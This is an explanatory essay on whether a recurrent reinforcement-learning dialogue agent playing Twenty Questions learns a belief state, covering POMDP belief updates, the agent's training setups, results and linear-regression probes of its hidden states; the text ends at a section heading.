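# Testing whether a recurrent dialogue network tracks a belief state, with regression and nearest-neighbour retrieval

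## Belief states in dialogue, and why a recurrent network might learn one

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to complete a task, such as booking a flight or finding a restaurant. It cannot observe what the person wants and must infer it from their words, which may be vague and which a speech recogniser may get wrong. An established way to handle this uncertainty is to keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the things the system cannot observe, and update it after every reply. Many neural dialogue systems have no such distribution built in. A recurrent neural network carries a vector of numbers, its *hidden state*, from one step to the next, and training determines what those numbers represent. Zhao and Eskenazi (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Learning for Dialog State Tracking and Management*, trained a recurrent network to play Twenty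 Questions and asked whether its hidden states approximate a belief state.

### What the system cannot observe

In Twenty Questions the user thinks of a famous person and the system asks yes/no questions until it is ready to guess. In a sample game from Zhao and Eskenazi, the system asks "Is this person male?" and the user replies "Yes I think so." The reply probably means yes, but it is weaker evidence than a flat "yes", and a system that treats the two the same loses information about how sure the user is.

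Spoken systems also have to cope with recognition errors. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the word error rate for conversational speech at 15% to 30% in settings such as public spaces and cars. Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but a perfect transcript of "I think so" is still ambiguous. In the approach that Young and colleagues review, the system keeps every plausible interpretation and assigns each one a probability. A single recognition error then does limited damage, and if the user repeats what they said, the probability of the right interpretation rises.

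The standard mathematical model for this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The version that Young and colleagues use has eight parts. The right-hand column shows what each part corresponds to in Twenty Questions.

| Part | Meaning | In Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible true states | which person the user has in mind |
| $A$ | the actions | questions and guesses |
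| $T(s' \mid s, a)$ | the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ | the person stays the same, whatever the system asks |
| $R(s, a)$ | the expected immediate reward | a gain for a right guess, a loss for a wrong one |
| $O$ | the possible observations | the user's replies |
| $Z(o \mid s', a)$ | the probability of observation $o$ | how often a user with this person in mind gives this reply to this question |
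| $\gamma$ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 | a win now counts for more than a win later |
| $b_0$ | the belief before anything has happened | everyone in the database is equally likely |

The *true state* is the actual value of what the system cannot observe. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the action, and not on how the state came about. (One could equally describe the true state as the list of answers the user really meant to give, which is how Zhao and Eskenazi set it up. For a single question about sex, the two descriptions come to the same thing.)

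### The Bayes update, worked once

Suppose the system holds a belief $b$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief in each state $s'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief for any changes the action may have caused. The factor $Z$ weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the same for every state and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In Twenty Questions the person never changes, so the sum equals the old belief $b(s')$.

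For example, a database might hold four people, two men and two women, all equally likely to be the target at the start. The system asks "Is this person male?" and gets a hedged yes. If users who mean yes give this reply 30% of the time, and users who mean no give it 10% of the time through carelessness or misunderstanding, the belief update depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which is three to one.

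| Person | Old belief | Probability of the reply | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Man 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Woman 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Woman 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

The products add up to 0.2, and dividing each by 0.2 gives the last column. The belief in "male" has gone from 0.5 to 0.75.

The reply is three times as likely to mean yes as no only because the starting probabilities were equal. With one man and three women in the database, the same words would give "male" a probability of 0.5. In the original game, a second hedged yes would raise the belief from 0.75 to 0.9 if it were independent of the first.

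### Why the belief is enough to act on

An agent needs to store more than the most probable state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) shows why with a now-standard example. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent receives +10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

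After the agent hears the tiger once on the left, the most probable state is "tiger on the left", with probability 0.85. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, which is worse than the reward of −1 for listening again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to about 0.97 and the expected value of opening the door rises to about +6.7. The most probable state is the same after both sounds, but the best action changes because the agent is less uncertain.

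The full distribution, on the other hand, loses nothing that matters. Statisticians call a summary of this sort a *sufficient statistic*: it keeps everything in the history that the task in hand requires. The argument is short. Let a plan $p$ be a complete set of instructions for what to do after each possible observation, and let $V_p(s)$ be the expected reward from following it when the true state is $s$. By the Markov property, $V_p(s)$ does not depend on the past. An agent that does not know the state can expect

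$$V_p(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, V_p(s)$$

so the history enters only through the weights $b(s)$. Two histories that lead to the same belief rank all plans in the same order. In the four-person game, one hedged yes leaves "male" at 0.75, and so do two hedged yeses and an equally hedged no. An optimal player should carry on identically after either.

This holds only if the state includes everything that affects future rewards. If a game caps wrong guesses, the state must include the number already made, even though the system can count them itself. The history must also include any rewards the learner receives, as *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) points out, because rewards can carry information about the true state. For example, a penalty for guessing Bill Gates is good evidence that the person is not Bill Gates.

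A network could in principle play perfectly without a full belief state, because the belief state is sufficient for choosing the best action but not necessary. The complete record of everything said so far is also sufficient, and *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) treats it as the trivial case. An agent may also need less than the belief. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes belief tracking as the standard reading of what a recurrent network's memory does, but argues that the memory need hold only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. If the best questions and guesses from here on are the same for two people in the database, a player loses nothing by failing to tell them apart.

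### Two updates of the same form

Exact belief updates are rarely practical. The designer has to know $T$ and $Z$, and Young and colleagues estimate that even a moderately sized dialogue system can easily have more than $10^{10}$ states. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error on rewards, mostly avoids the calculation. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the network compresses the history into a learned vector.

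The Twenty Questions agent uses a type of recurrent network called a *long short-term memory*, or LSTM. Its learned gates control how much old memory to keep, how much of the new input to write in and how much to pass on as output. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, put an LSTM layer inside a network that plays Atari video games by estimating Q-values, and called the result a *deep recurrent Q-network*, or DRQN. A Q-value is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect after taking a given action.

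Their reason was partial observability. A single screen of the game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Earlier networks took the last four screens as input to get around this, while the DRQN received one screen at a time and had to keep information from earlier screens in memory. It played well even when Hausknecht and Stone blanked out each screen with probability one half. They concluded that recurrence helps a network estimate the underlying state of the game. However, their evidence was mostly scores, along with pictures of the screen sequences that most strongly activated individual LSTM units. Neither is a comparison with a belief state.

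The case for expecting a belief state in such a network comes from setting two equations side by side, as Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, do. The Bayes update, with its details folded into one function $f$, and the update of a recurrent network are

$$b' = f(b, a, o) \qquad\qquad h' = u(h, x)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and the input $x$ consists of the latest action and observation. Both take an old summary and one new piece of evidence and return a new summary. The function $f$ is fixed by probability theory, while training shapes $u$. Training also pushes in a helpful direction: the network has to predict long-term reward from $h$ alone, the belief is sufficient for that prediction, and so a $u$ that imitated $f$ would do the job. Zhao and Eskenazi go a step further in their notation. They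 write the network's update as $b_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(o_t, b_{t-1})$, using the usual letter for a belief, and call $b_t$ an approximation of the belief state before they have tested whether it is one.

But the shared form is weak evidence that a recurrent network learns a belief state, because any memory that changes one step at a time has it. A counter that adds 1 at every turn and ignores the user fits $h' = u(h, x)$, and so does a recurrent network with random weights. Lambrechts and colleagues treat the parallel as a reason to run an experiment, in which they compare trained networks with exact beliefs.

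The tiger problem is a more troublesome case because an agent can act optimally in it without storing any probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the optimal policy reduces to a small graph. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. To follow this policy, it needs to store only its current position in the graph, which it updates recurrently.

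The pointer's position carries all the information in the belief state, because an experimenter who knows that listening is 85% accurate can translate every position into a probability (one ahead on the left means 0.85). But the agent doesn't apply Bayes' rule, and if the accuracy of listening fell to 65%, the same position would correspond to a different belief. The claim that a network "tracks a belief state" can therefore mean that its hidden states carry the information in the belief or, more strongly, that it computes with probabilities in something like the way the equation does. Reading information out of a hidden state provides evidence about the weaker claim.

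### Explicit and implicit dialogue state

None of this arises when designers build the belief state into the system. The systems in Young and colleagues' review compute an explicit distribution, using approximations to keep it manageable. Some keep a short list of the likeliest states. Others split the user's goal into *slots*, the separate entries of the dialogue state, and track each one more or less independently. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Generation and Snapshot Learning in Neural Dialogue Systems*, used slot trackers inside a neural system for finding restaurants in Cambridge. The trackers output a probability for each possible value of food, price range and area. They can be wrong, but anyone can read their output and score it against what the user asked for.

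Someone has to annotate dialogues with the correct slot values before the trackers can learn from them. Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, gave this as a reason to do without trackers. They also argued that separately trained parts interrupt the training signal through the network. Their in-car assistant leaves the dialogue state implicit in the vectors of an LSTM.

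Liu and Lane (2017), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking*, used a single LSTM state to summarise the conversation and trained the network on labelled examples to produce a distribution for each slot from that state. They expected the system to do better if it also received its own earlier slot estimates as input, but accuracy on the user's combined goals fell slightly, from 76.6% to 75.3%. Perhaps the hidden state already held the information in the extra input. Liu and Lane attributed the drop mainly to sparse data, and the difference is too small to show which explanation is right.

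Explicit belief states are still in use. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque hidden state of RWKV, a recent recurrent architecture, with two named quantities, an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The network learns to compute both, so their values may not agree with Bayes' rule, but an experimenter knows which quantities to examine.

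In an implicit system, the hidden state is an unlabelled list of numbers. We can't infer its contents from good play, since the tiger agent plays perfectly with a pointer rather than a belief. Implicit systems therefore need a test of whether the hidden state contains a belief, which explicit trackers do not need.

The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple model that an experimenter fits after training to predict some quantity from the hidden states, leaving the network unchanged. For the four-person game, the experimenter would record the hidden state after each reply over many games, note whether the person was male, fit a linear classifier on most of the games and check its accuracy on the rest. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach in language research to about 2015, so it was new when Zhao and Eskenazi ran their tests. Belinkov also warns that a successful probe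 shows a correlation, and that the network may not use the information the probe finds.

The choice of target also matters for belief states. A probe can correctly predict the true state, "male", even if the network's hidden state is the same after "yes" as after "I think so". Such a network has lost the difference between near-certainty and a probability of 0.75.

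## The Twenty Questions agent that was tested

A conventional dialogue system passes each reply through a chain of separate programs. One extracts the meaning, a state tracker combines it with what came before, and a policy chooses what to say next. Zhao and Eskenazi replaced all three with a single network. They objected that in a chain it is hard to find which program caused a dialogue to fail, and that retraining one program disrupts the later ones, which were trained on its old output. In a single network, training on the reward for winning a game can adjust every step, from interpreting a reply to deciding when to guess. They built the system to win games and analysed it for a belief state afterwards.

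### The simulated user

The agent trained for 120,000 steps with a simulated user. At the start of each game, the simulator picks one of 100 famous people, all equally likely, from Freebase, a public database of facts. The agent chooses its questions from a fixed list of 31: nine about birthplace, eight about profession, five about nationality, four about degrees, three about birthday and two about gender. Seven questions would be enough to identify one person in 100 if each halved the remaining candidates, but real questions rarely split a list so evenly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has language models play a freer version, in which they write their own questions and have at most 20 turns.

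When the agent asks a question, the simulator first selects the user's answer, which can be yes, no or unknown. Each attribute has a 5% chance of being treated as unknown to the user, in which case the simulator gives that answer to every question about it. The simulator then puts the answer into words by sampling from expressions that Zhao and Eskenazi took from Switchboard, a corpus of recorded telephone conversations. They collected 508 distinct ways of saying yes, 445 of saying no and 251 of saying "I don't know". The simulator uses an expression more often if it was more common in the corpus.

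The utterances came from phone calls in which nobody was playing Twenty Questions. Graduate students had tagged each one with its function in the conversation, following the rules in Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca's (1997) *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation*, and Zhao and Eskenazi sorted the tags into "yes", "no" and "unknown". The "yes" pool combines direct yes answers with expressions of agreement, which are more than three times as common in the corpus. Similar replies can also fall into different pools. The manual gives "I guess" as an example of an affirmative answer and "I guess so" as an example of a maybe, so the first counts as "yes" and the second as "unknown". Among 942 utterances with the "no" tag, Jurafsky and colleagues counted 709 that were just the word "no", but also 11 that were "uh-huh" and four that were "yes" or "yeah". Zhao and Eskenazi removed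 irrelevant utterances, possibly including some of these.

The simulated user's replies are therefore always based on a definite answer, and a hedged reply is evidence only because its wording is more common in one pool than in another. Those frequencies are the observation probabilities $Z$ of the Bayes update. Anyone with the simulator could use them to calculate the exact belief at any point in a game. Zhao and Eskenazi released their code but did not report that calculation.

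The agent can guess whenever it likes, and it wins if the guess is right. It loses if it uses up 10 guesses, if the game reaches 100 steps, or if the answers it has recorded match nobody in the database. Despite the game's name, there is no 20-question limit. The reward is 30 for a win, −30 for a loss and −5 for each wrong guess, so a win on the third guess is worth 20 before discounting.

### One question, step by step

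The agent can speak to the user, by asking one of the 31 questions or making a guess, or it can edit a form that Zhao and Eskenazi call the *query hypothesis*. The form has one slot for each question, and every slot starts as "unknown". After the user replies to a question, the agent writes yes, no or unknown into the slot for that question, and the database looks up the people who fit the hypothesis. A mask on the network's outputs forces the agent to alternate between speaking and editing the form, so each question takes two network steps.

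Suppose that 60 of the 100 people are men. A game might then begin like this:

| Step | Last action | User's words | People who fit | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 100 | ask "Is this person male?" |
| 2 | asked "Is this person male?" | "Yes I think so" | 100 | write "yes" |
| 3 | wrote "yes" | none | 60 | ask "Is this person an artist?" |

The network's input consists of the last action, the user's words and the number of people who fit. The words are encoded as a *bag of bigrams*, which records which pairs of neighbouring words occur in the reply ("I think", "think so") but not the order of the pairs. The network compresses the input into 30 numbers and passes them to an LSTM, which updates a hidden state of 256 numbers. Two smaller networks, or *heads*, take the hidden state as their input. One estimates a Q-value for each of the 31 questions and for guessing.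 The other estimates Q-values for writing yes, no and unknown. Outside training, the agent takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value. At least one later agent, in *Learning-to-Ask* (2018), builds directly on this design. It also plays Twenty Questions and uses a recurrent network to maintain what the paper calls belief states.

Each slot in the hypothesis holds a single value, so the hypothesis cannot represent uncertainty. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (Dhingra, Li and colleagues, 2016) criticises Zhao and Eskenazi's system, among others, for this. The agent Dhingra, Li and colleagues built calculates a probability for every row of the database and uses a summary of those probabilities to choose its next action. The Twenty Questions agent can preserve the difference between a firm yes and a doubtful one only in its hidden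 state, so the hidden state is the right place to look for a belief.

However, the input makes part of the task easy. At step 3 the network receives its own "yes" as the last action, one step after it received the question. A network that only stored such pairs would build up a list of answers as accurate as its entries in the hypothesis. It would appear to hold accurate information about the true state without recording how strong the evidence was.

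### Three ways of training

Zhao and Eskenazi compared three systems, which they call the baseline, RL and Hybrid-RL.

The RL agent learns from the rewards of the game. After each action, training moves the network's estimate of that action's value towards

$$r + 0.99 \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $h'$ is the next hidden state and 0.99 is the discount factor. A network that supplies its own targets in this way can oscillate or diverge, as Hausknecht and Stone explain. The usual remedies, which Zhao and Eskenazi also adopted, are to train on steps sampled from a memory of past games and to calculate the targets with an older copy of the network. While it is learning, the agent also takes random actions, all the time at first and one time in ten by the end.

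A reward at the end of a game gives little help with learning that "uh, not a whole lot" means no. Zhao and Eskenazi therefore added small rewards for narrowing down the list. If $d$ people fit the hypothesis, its *potential* is

$$\phi = 2\left(1 - \frac{d}{100}\right)$$

or zero if nobody fits, and each step pays 0.99 times the new potential minus the old one. In the example, writing "yes" takes $d$ from 100 to 60 and pays about 0.79. Rewards of this form speed up learning without changing which policy is best. They do not reveal the right answer, though: writing "no" would have left 40 people and paid about 1.19.

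Hybrid-RL also receives the correct answers. The simulator has a record of what the user meant, and the agent earns an extra reward of 1 whenever it writes the correct value. Because the database is predictable, Zhao and Eskenazi could also work out what would follow from each of the three possible entries after a reply. They added all three outcomes to the training memory, so the agent learned about "no" and "unknown" even when it had written "yes".

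An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels would treat all wrong answers as equally bad. Zhao and Eskenazi give the example of an email assistant that has to decide whether the user wants to send, edit or delete a message. If the user wants to send it, "delete" is a much worse mistake than "edit". A Q-value can take that into account because it includes what happens afterwards.

The baseline does use such a classifier, an LSTM trained on labels to identify the answer to the latest question. A separate DRQN learns when to ask and when to guess. It trains on games in which the hypothesis is always correct, so it isn't exposed to the classifier's mistakes until the two are combined.

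### Results

Hybrid-RL receives an extra reward, which makes total reward a poor basis for comparison, so Zhao and Eskenazi compared the systems by win rate and game length. They also recorded 10,000 samples of play from each trained system to measure how accurately it filled in the hypothesis. In the last three columns of the table, the first number is precision (how often the user meant this value when the agent wrote it) and the second is recall (how often the agent wrote this value when the user meant it).

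| System | Win rate | Average turns | "Unknown" | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.5% | 12.2 | 0.99 / 0.60 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| RL | 85.6% | 21.6 | 0.21 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.51 |
| Hybrid-RL | 90.5% | 19.22 | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

During training, Zhao and Eskenazi scored each agent over 200 games at a time. If the final win rates come from a similar number of games, their standard errors are two or three percentage points. Hybrid-RL's lead over RL could then be luck, but the gap between either agent and the baseline is too large for that. Hybrid-RL clearly learned faster. The RL agent did poorly early on because it could hardly win until it filled in slots correctly, and it had to learn that from rewards that arrived many steps later. Dhingra and colleagues had a similar problem. With a moderately sized database, their fully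 neural agent almost always failed from a random start, so they first had to train it to imitate a hand-written one.

The baseline interprets replies most accurately but plays the game worst. An agent with a 96% chance of interpreting each reply correctly will get ten in a row right only about two-thirds of the time. The baseline's policy did not learn to account for these errors, and it guesses after far fewer turns than the other two.

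The RL agent records "unknown" far too often if judged as a classifier. In about four out of five of these cases, the user meant yes or no. The agent also fails to record almost half of the "no" answers as "no". Most of those must have been recorded as "unknown", since its "yes" entries are nearly always right.

Ignoring any reply that is even slightly ambiguous makes sense as long as there are other useful questions left. Suppose a reply leaves the agent 95% sure that the user means yes. If it writes "yes", there is a 5% chance that it strikes the right person off the list, which usually turns a win worth 30 into a loss of 30. This lowers the expected reward by about 3. If it writes "unknown", the list stays the same and the agent can ask something else. Another question takes two steps, which reduces the value of a win by only 0.6 at a discount of 0.99 per step.

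Zhao and Eskenazi attribute the missing noes to ambiguity, but I doubt it accounts for all of them, given how many noes in the corpus are the plain word "no".

A "no" often rules out very few people (for example, most of the 100 are presumably not citizens of an Asian country), so the agent may have lost little by leaving such answers out.

Each entry in the hypothesis is thus a decision about what is safe to write, and the agent may write "unknown" whether the reply was probably a yes or probably a no. Slot-filling accuracy cannot show whether the network holds a belief, so Zhao and Eskenazi examined the hidden state.

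### The samples behind the two tests

The true state is the list of answers the user meant to give. It has 31 slots, each with one of four values: not yet asked, yes, no or unknown. "Unknown" here means that the user doesn't know the answer, whereas in the hypothesis it can also mean that the agent did not commit to an answer. Because the agent chose the questions, only the meanings of the replies are hidden from it.

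The 31-slot true state does not include the number of guesses made so far, although the best action depends on it. Zhao and Eskenazi tested for this number separately with a linear regression, which grew more accurate over training. Their other test, nearest-neighbour retrieval, compares hidden states with the true state, and its errors fell over training.

Both tests used Hybrid-RL, at checkpoints saved after 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps. Zhao and Eskenazi had each checkpoint play against the simulator greedily, always taking the action with the highest estimated value, and recorded 10,000 samples from each. If one sample is one turn, that is roughly 500 games at about 19 turns per game. Samples from the same game are far from independent, because neighbouring turns share nearly all their answers.

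The choice of Hybrid-RL matters because its training included the correct answers. The head that fills in slots uses the hidden state, so every label reward trained the network to represent the latest answer there. The labels did not directly reward keeping that answer after filling the slot, so any longer memory had to come from its usefulness for later questions and guesses. Zhao and Eskenazi did not report either test for the RL agent, so their results don't show how much of the true state a network would represent if it learned from the game's rewards alone.

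The three sets of samples also come from different games. An early checkpoint may ask different questions from a later one, and may guess sooner or more often, so both the games and the network differ between checkpoints.

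## Predicting a feature of the dialogue by linear regression

Zhao and Eskenazi first tested whether a linear regression on the hidden state could predict the number of guesses made so far. An agent that has used nine of its ten guesses should be much more certain of its answer than one that has used none.

### Fitting the regression

Each of the 10,000 samples from a checkpoint pairs the 256 numbers of the hidden state, $h_i$, with the number of guesses made so far, $y_i$. For each of the three checkpoints, Zhao and Eskenazi fitted a separate regression to 80% of the pairs and tested it on the other 20%.

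The regression predicts the count as a weighted sum of the 256 numbers plus a constant, $\hat{y}_i = w_0 + w^\top h_i$. Zhao and Eskenazi added an L2 penalty on the weights, which makes the method *ridge regression*. It chooses the constant and the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w_0 - w^\top h_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{256} w_j^2$$

The first sum is the squared error on the training pairs. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty usually leaves out the constant $w_0$, since shrinking it would pull every prediction towards zero instead of towards the average.

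The penalty helps because many of the numbers in a hidden state rise and fall together. Suppose two of them are almost always equal. Weights of 1 and 1 then fit the training data about as well as weights of 101 and −99. On new games, though, the large weights would turn any small difference between the two numbers into a large error. The penalty favours the small weights because their squares add up to 2, while those of the large weights add up to 20,002.

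Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that ridge regression shrinks the fit most in the directions where the data vary least. Along a direction in which the training states have a total squared spread of $d^2$, it keeps a fraction $d^2/(d^2+\lambda)$ of what ordinary least squares would fit. With $\lambda = 100$, it keeps 90% where $d^2$ is 900, half where $d^2$ is 100, and 9% where $d^2$ is 10.

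The penalty biases the predictions slightly but makes them less sensitive to chance features of the training sample, which is usually worthwhile. In a probe, however, a strong penalty can hide the count if the network stores it in a direction along which its hidden states hardly vary. Experimenters normally try several values of $\lambda$ on held-out data. Zhao and Eskenazi do not report which value they used.

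### Reading R²

The score on the test pairs is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean guess count. The denominator is the squared error of a predictor that ignores the hidden state and always answers with the mean. A perfect regression scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0. On new data a regression can also do worse than the mean, so Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, give the possible range as minus infinity to 1.

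Zhao and Eskenazi write $r^2$ and call it the "correlation of determination", which could mean either this formula or the squared correlation between predicted and true counts. The two can differ on test data. For example, if the true counts are 0, 2 and 4 and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3, the squared correlation is 1 but $R^2$ is 0.75, because the predictions vary half as much as the true counts. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, shows that the squared correlation tends to be higher, but that the gap is small for ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty. The ambiguity probably matters little here.

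### The guess-count result

$R^2$ rose from 0.05 at the first checkpoint to 0.51 and then 0.77. Converting these scores into errors measured in guesses requires the variance of the guess count, which Zhao and Eskenazi do not report. The last column of the table assumes a variance of 4 at every checkpoint, which gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of $\sqrt{4(1-R^2)}$.

| Predictor | $R^2$ | Typical error, in guesses |
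|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the mean | 0 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state after 20,000 steps | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Hidden state after 50,000 steps | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Hidden state after 100,000 steps | 0.77 | 0.96 |

At 20,000 steps, the regression predicts almost nothing from the hidden state. At 100,000 steps, it explains most of the variance, but the typical error has only about halved, and a predictor that is off by one guess can't reliably distinguish three guesses from four.

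Overfitting doesn't explain these scores, since it lowers $R^2$ on test data. If an experimenter fits 256 weights to 8,000 independent samples by ordinary least squares, Tipton's formula gives a test $R^2$ of about −0.03 at best for a hidden state with no information about the count. Samples from the same game are not independent, which complicates this estimate.

The missing variance is a bigger problem when comparing checkpoints. As Hawinkel and colleagues point out, $R^2$ depends on the outcome's distribution as well as on the quality of the predictions. A typical error of 0.96 guesses gives an $R^2$ of 0.77 if the variance is 4, but only 0.08 if the variance is 1. The variance may well have changed between checkpoints, since each played its own games. An agent that never needed more than three guesses would have made 0, 1 or 2 guesses before each decision, so the variance of the count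 could not exceed 1. An $R^2$ of 0.77 would then mean a typical error of less than half a guess.

The most natural explanation for such a large rise is still that training improved the network's record of its guesses. The three scores cannot show how much of the rise comes from that improvement and how much from a change in the games.

### A count of observed events

The agent's input includes its own last action, so the count can be computed from it by adding 1 each time that action was a guess. A belief state for the count would therefore put probability 1 on the right number at every turn. The hedged replies that make the game hard do not affect this calculation, so a network that could not tell "yes" from "no" could still score an $R^2$ of 1 on this test.

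Counting is also easy for an LSTM. Besides the hidden state $h_t$, an LSTM carries a second vector, the *memory cell* $c_t$. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain how a single entry of the cell can serve as a counter. Its update is

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

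where $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content. To count guesses, the network can hold $f_t$ at 1, so that it keeps the old total, set $\tilde{c}_t$ to 1, and open $i_t$ only when the last action was a guess. Weiss and colleagues found that LSTMs do learn this sort of solution. They trained one with 10 units to recognise strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It saw strings with up to 100 of each letter in training and remained accurate up to 256. A game with at most 10 guesses asks for much less.

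Even so, a recurrent network does not automatically keep the information it receives. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) tested Mamba, a recent recurrent architecture for language models, on lists of names and professions. The experimenters fitted linear probes to the recurrent state after a target entry had gone by, to test whether it still held the person's profession. The probes did better, and succeeded at earlier layers, when the list flagged the target entry as important. Mamba had received the profession in both cases, but stored it less well without the flag.

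The guess-count result is evidence of learned memory in this sense. Hybrid-RL's extra rewards depended on interpreting replies correctly, not on the number of guesses. If the network learned to store that number, it was probably because the number helps predict the outcome of the game.

The guess count can only go up during a game, so a hidden state that recorded only how long the game had lasted would also predict it to some extent. A regression of the count on the step number alone would show how much of the 0.77 this could account for, but Zhao and Eskenazi did not report one.

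Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used a comparison that helps to separate memory from inference. They had language models play games with hidden information and fitted linear probes to predict the hidden variables from the models' internal vectors. They then fitted linear predictors directly to the information in the prompt. For one hidden variable, the probability with which an opponent chose each of two actions, the direct predictor predicted almost as well as the probe, which makes sense because the frequency of the opponent's past actions is already a good estimate.

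The models had to infer the opponent's type from the opponent's behaviour and the rules of the game. The direct predictor stayed near chance for this feature, and predictions from the internal vectors were more accurate. The models had evidently computed something from their observations that a weighted sum of those observations does not contain.

In the same comparison for the guess count, the hidden state could not improve the prediction. A linear predictor with one input per step, equal to 1 if the agent guessed at that step and 0 otherwise, already reaches an $R^2$ of 1 by giving every input a weight of 1.

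### What a linear readout can miss

A linear regression works well only if the count rises in roughly equal steps along some direction in the space of hidden states. The agent's training does not require this. Each head that estimates Q-values has a layer of 128 nonlinear units between the hidden state and its output, so it can use information that lies along a curve.

The LSTM counter shows how much this can matter. Zhao and Eskenazi fitted their regression to the LSTM's output, which passes the counter through tanh, and tanh flattens out as it approaches 1. The table compares a counter that goes up by 1 per guess with one that goes up by 0.1, when the output gate is fully open.

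| Guesses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, counting in steps of 1 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Output, counting in steps of 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.716 |

If every count from 0 to 9 is equally common, the best straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.40 for the first set of outputs and 0.99 for the second. Yet the exact count can be worked out from either counter's output. A low $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence that a network has failed to store something. The early network, which scored 0.05 at 20,000 steps, may have stored no record of its guesses, or it may have stored one in a form that a straight line fits badly.

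A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, can fit a curved relationship. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives an extreme example from networks that model molecules. The experimenters subtracted from the networks' internal vectors everything that a linear regression could predict from chemical composition. They then tried to recover average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. Ridge regression scored about −0.003, while boosted decision trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same vectors, which shows that the vectors still held the information in a nonlinear form.

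The paper treats the trees' success as a reason to prefer linear probes, because the trees rebuilt a signal that the experimenters had meant to remove. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) objects more broadly that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed through its own power, so its score is weak evidence about the network. Experimenters need to control for this with any kind of probe.

Linear regression sometimes fails because of how the target is defined. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, but linear probes could not, so the network at first seemed to store the board nonlinearly. Linear probes then succeeded when experimenters used them to predict whether the piece belonged to the player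 about to move or to the opponent. The colour of a piece depends on that and on whose turn it is, but it is not a weighted sum of the two.

A linear regression can also reach a high $R^2$ when the network stores the quantity along a curve rather than a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text, a quantity similar to the guess count, so that it can break the line in the right place. A linear probe predicted the number with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the internal vectors lay along a twisting curve that needed about six dimensions. The probe had found a direction along which the curve advances fairly steadily.

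### Observable and hidden features in a card game

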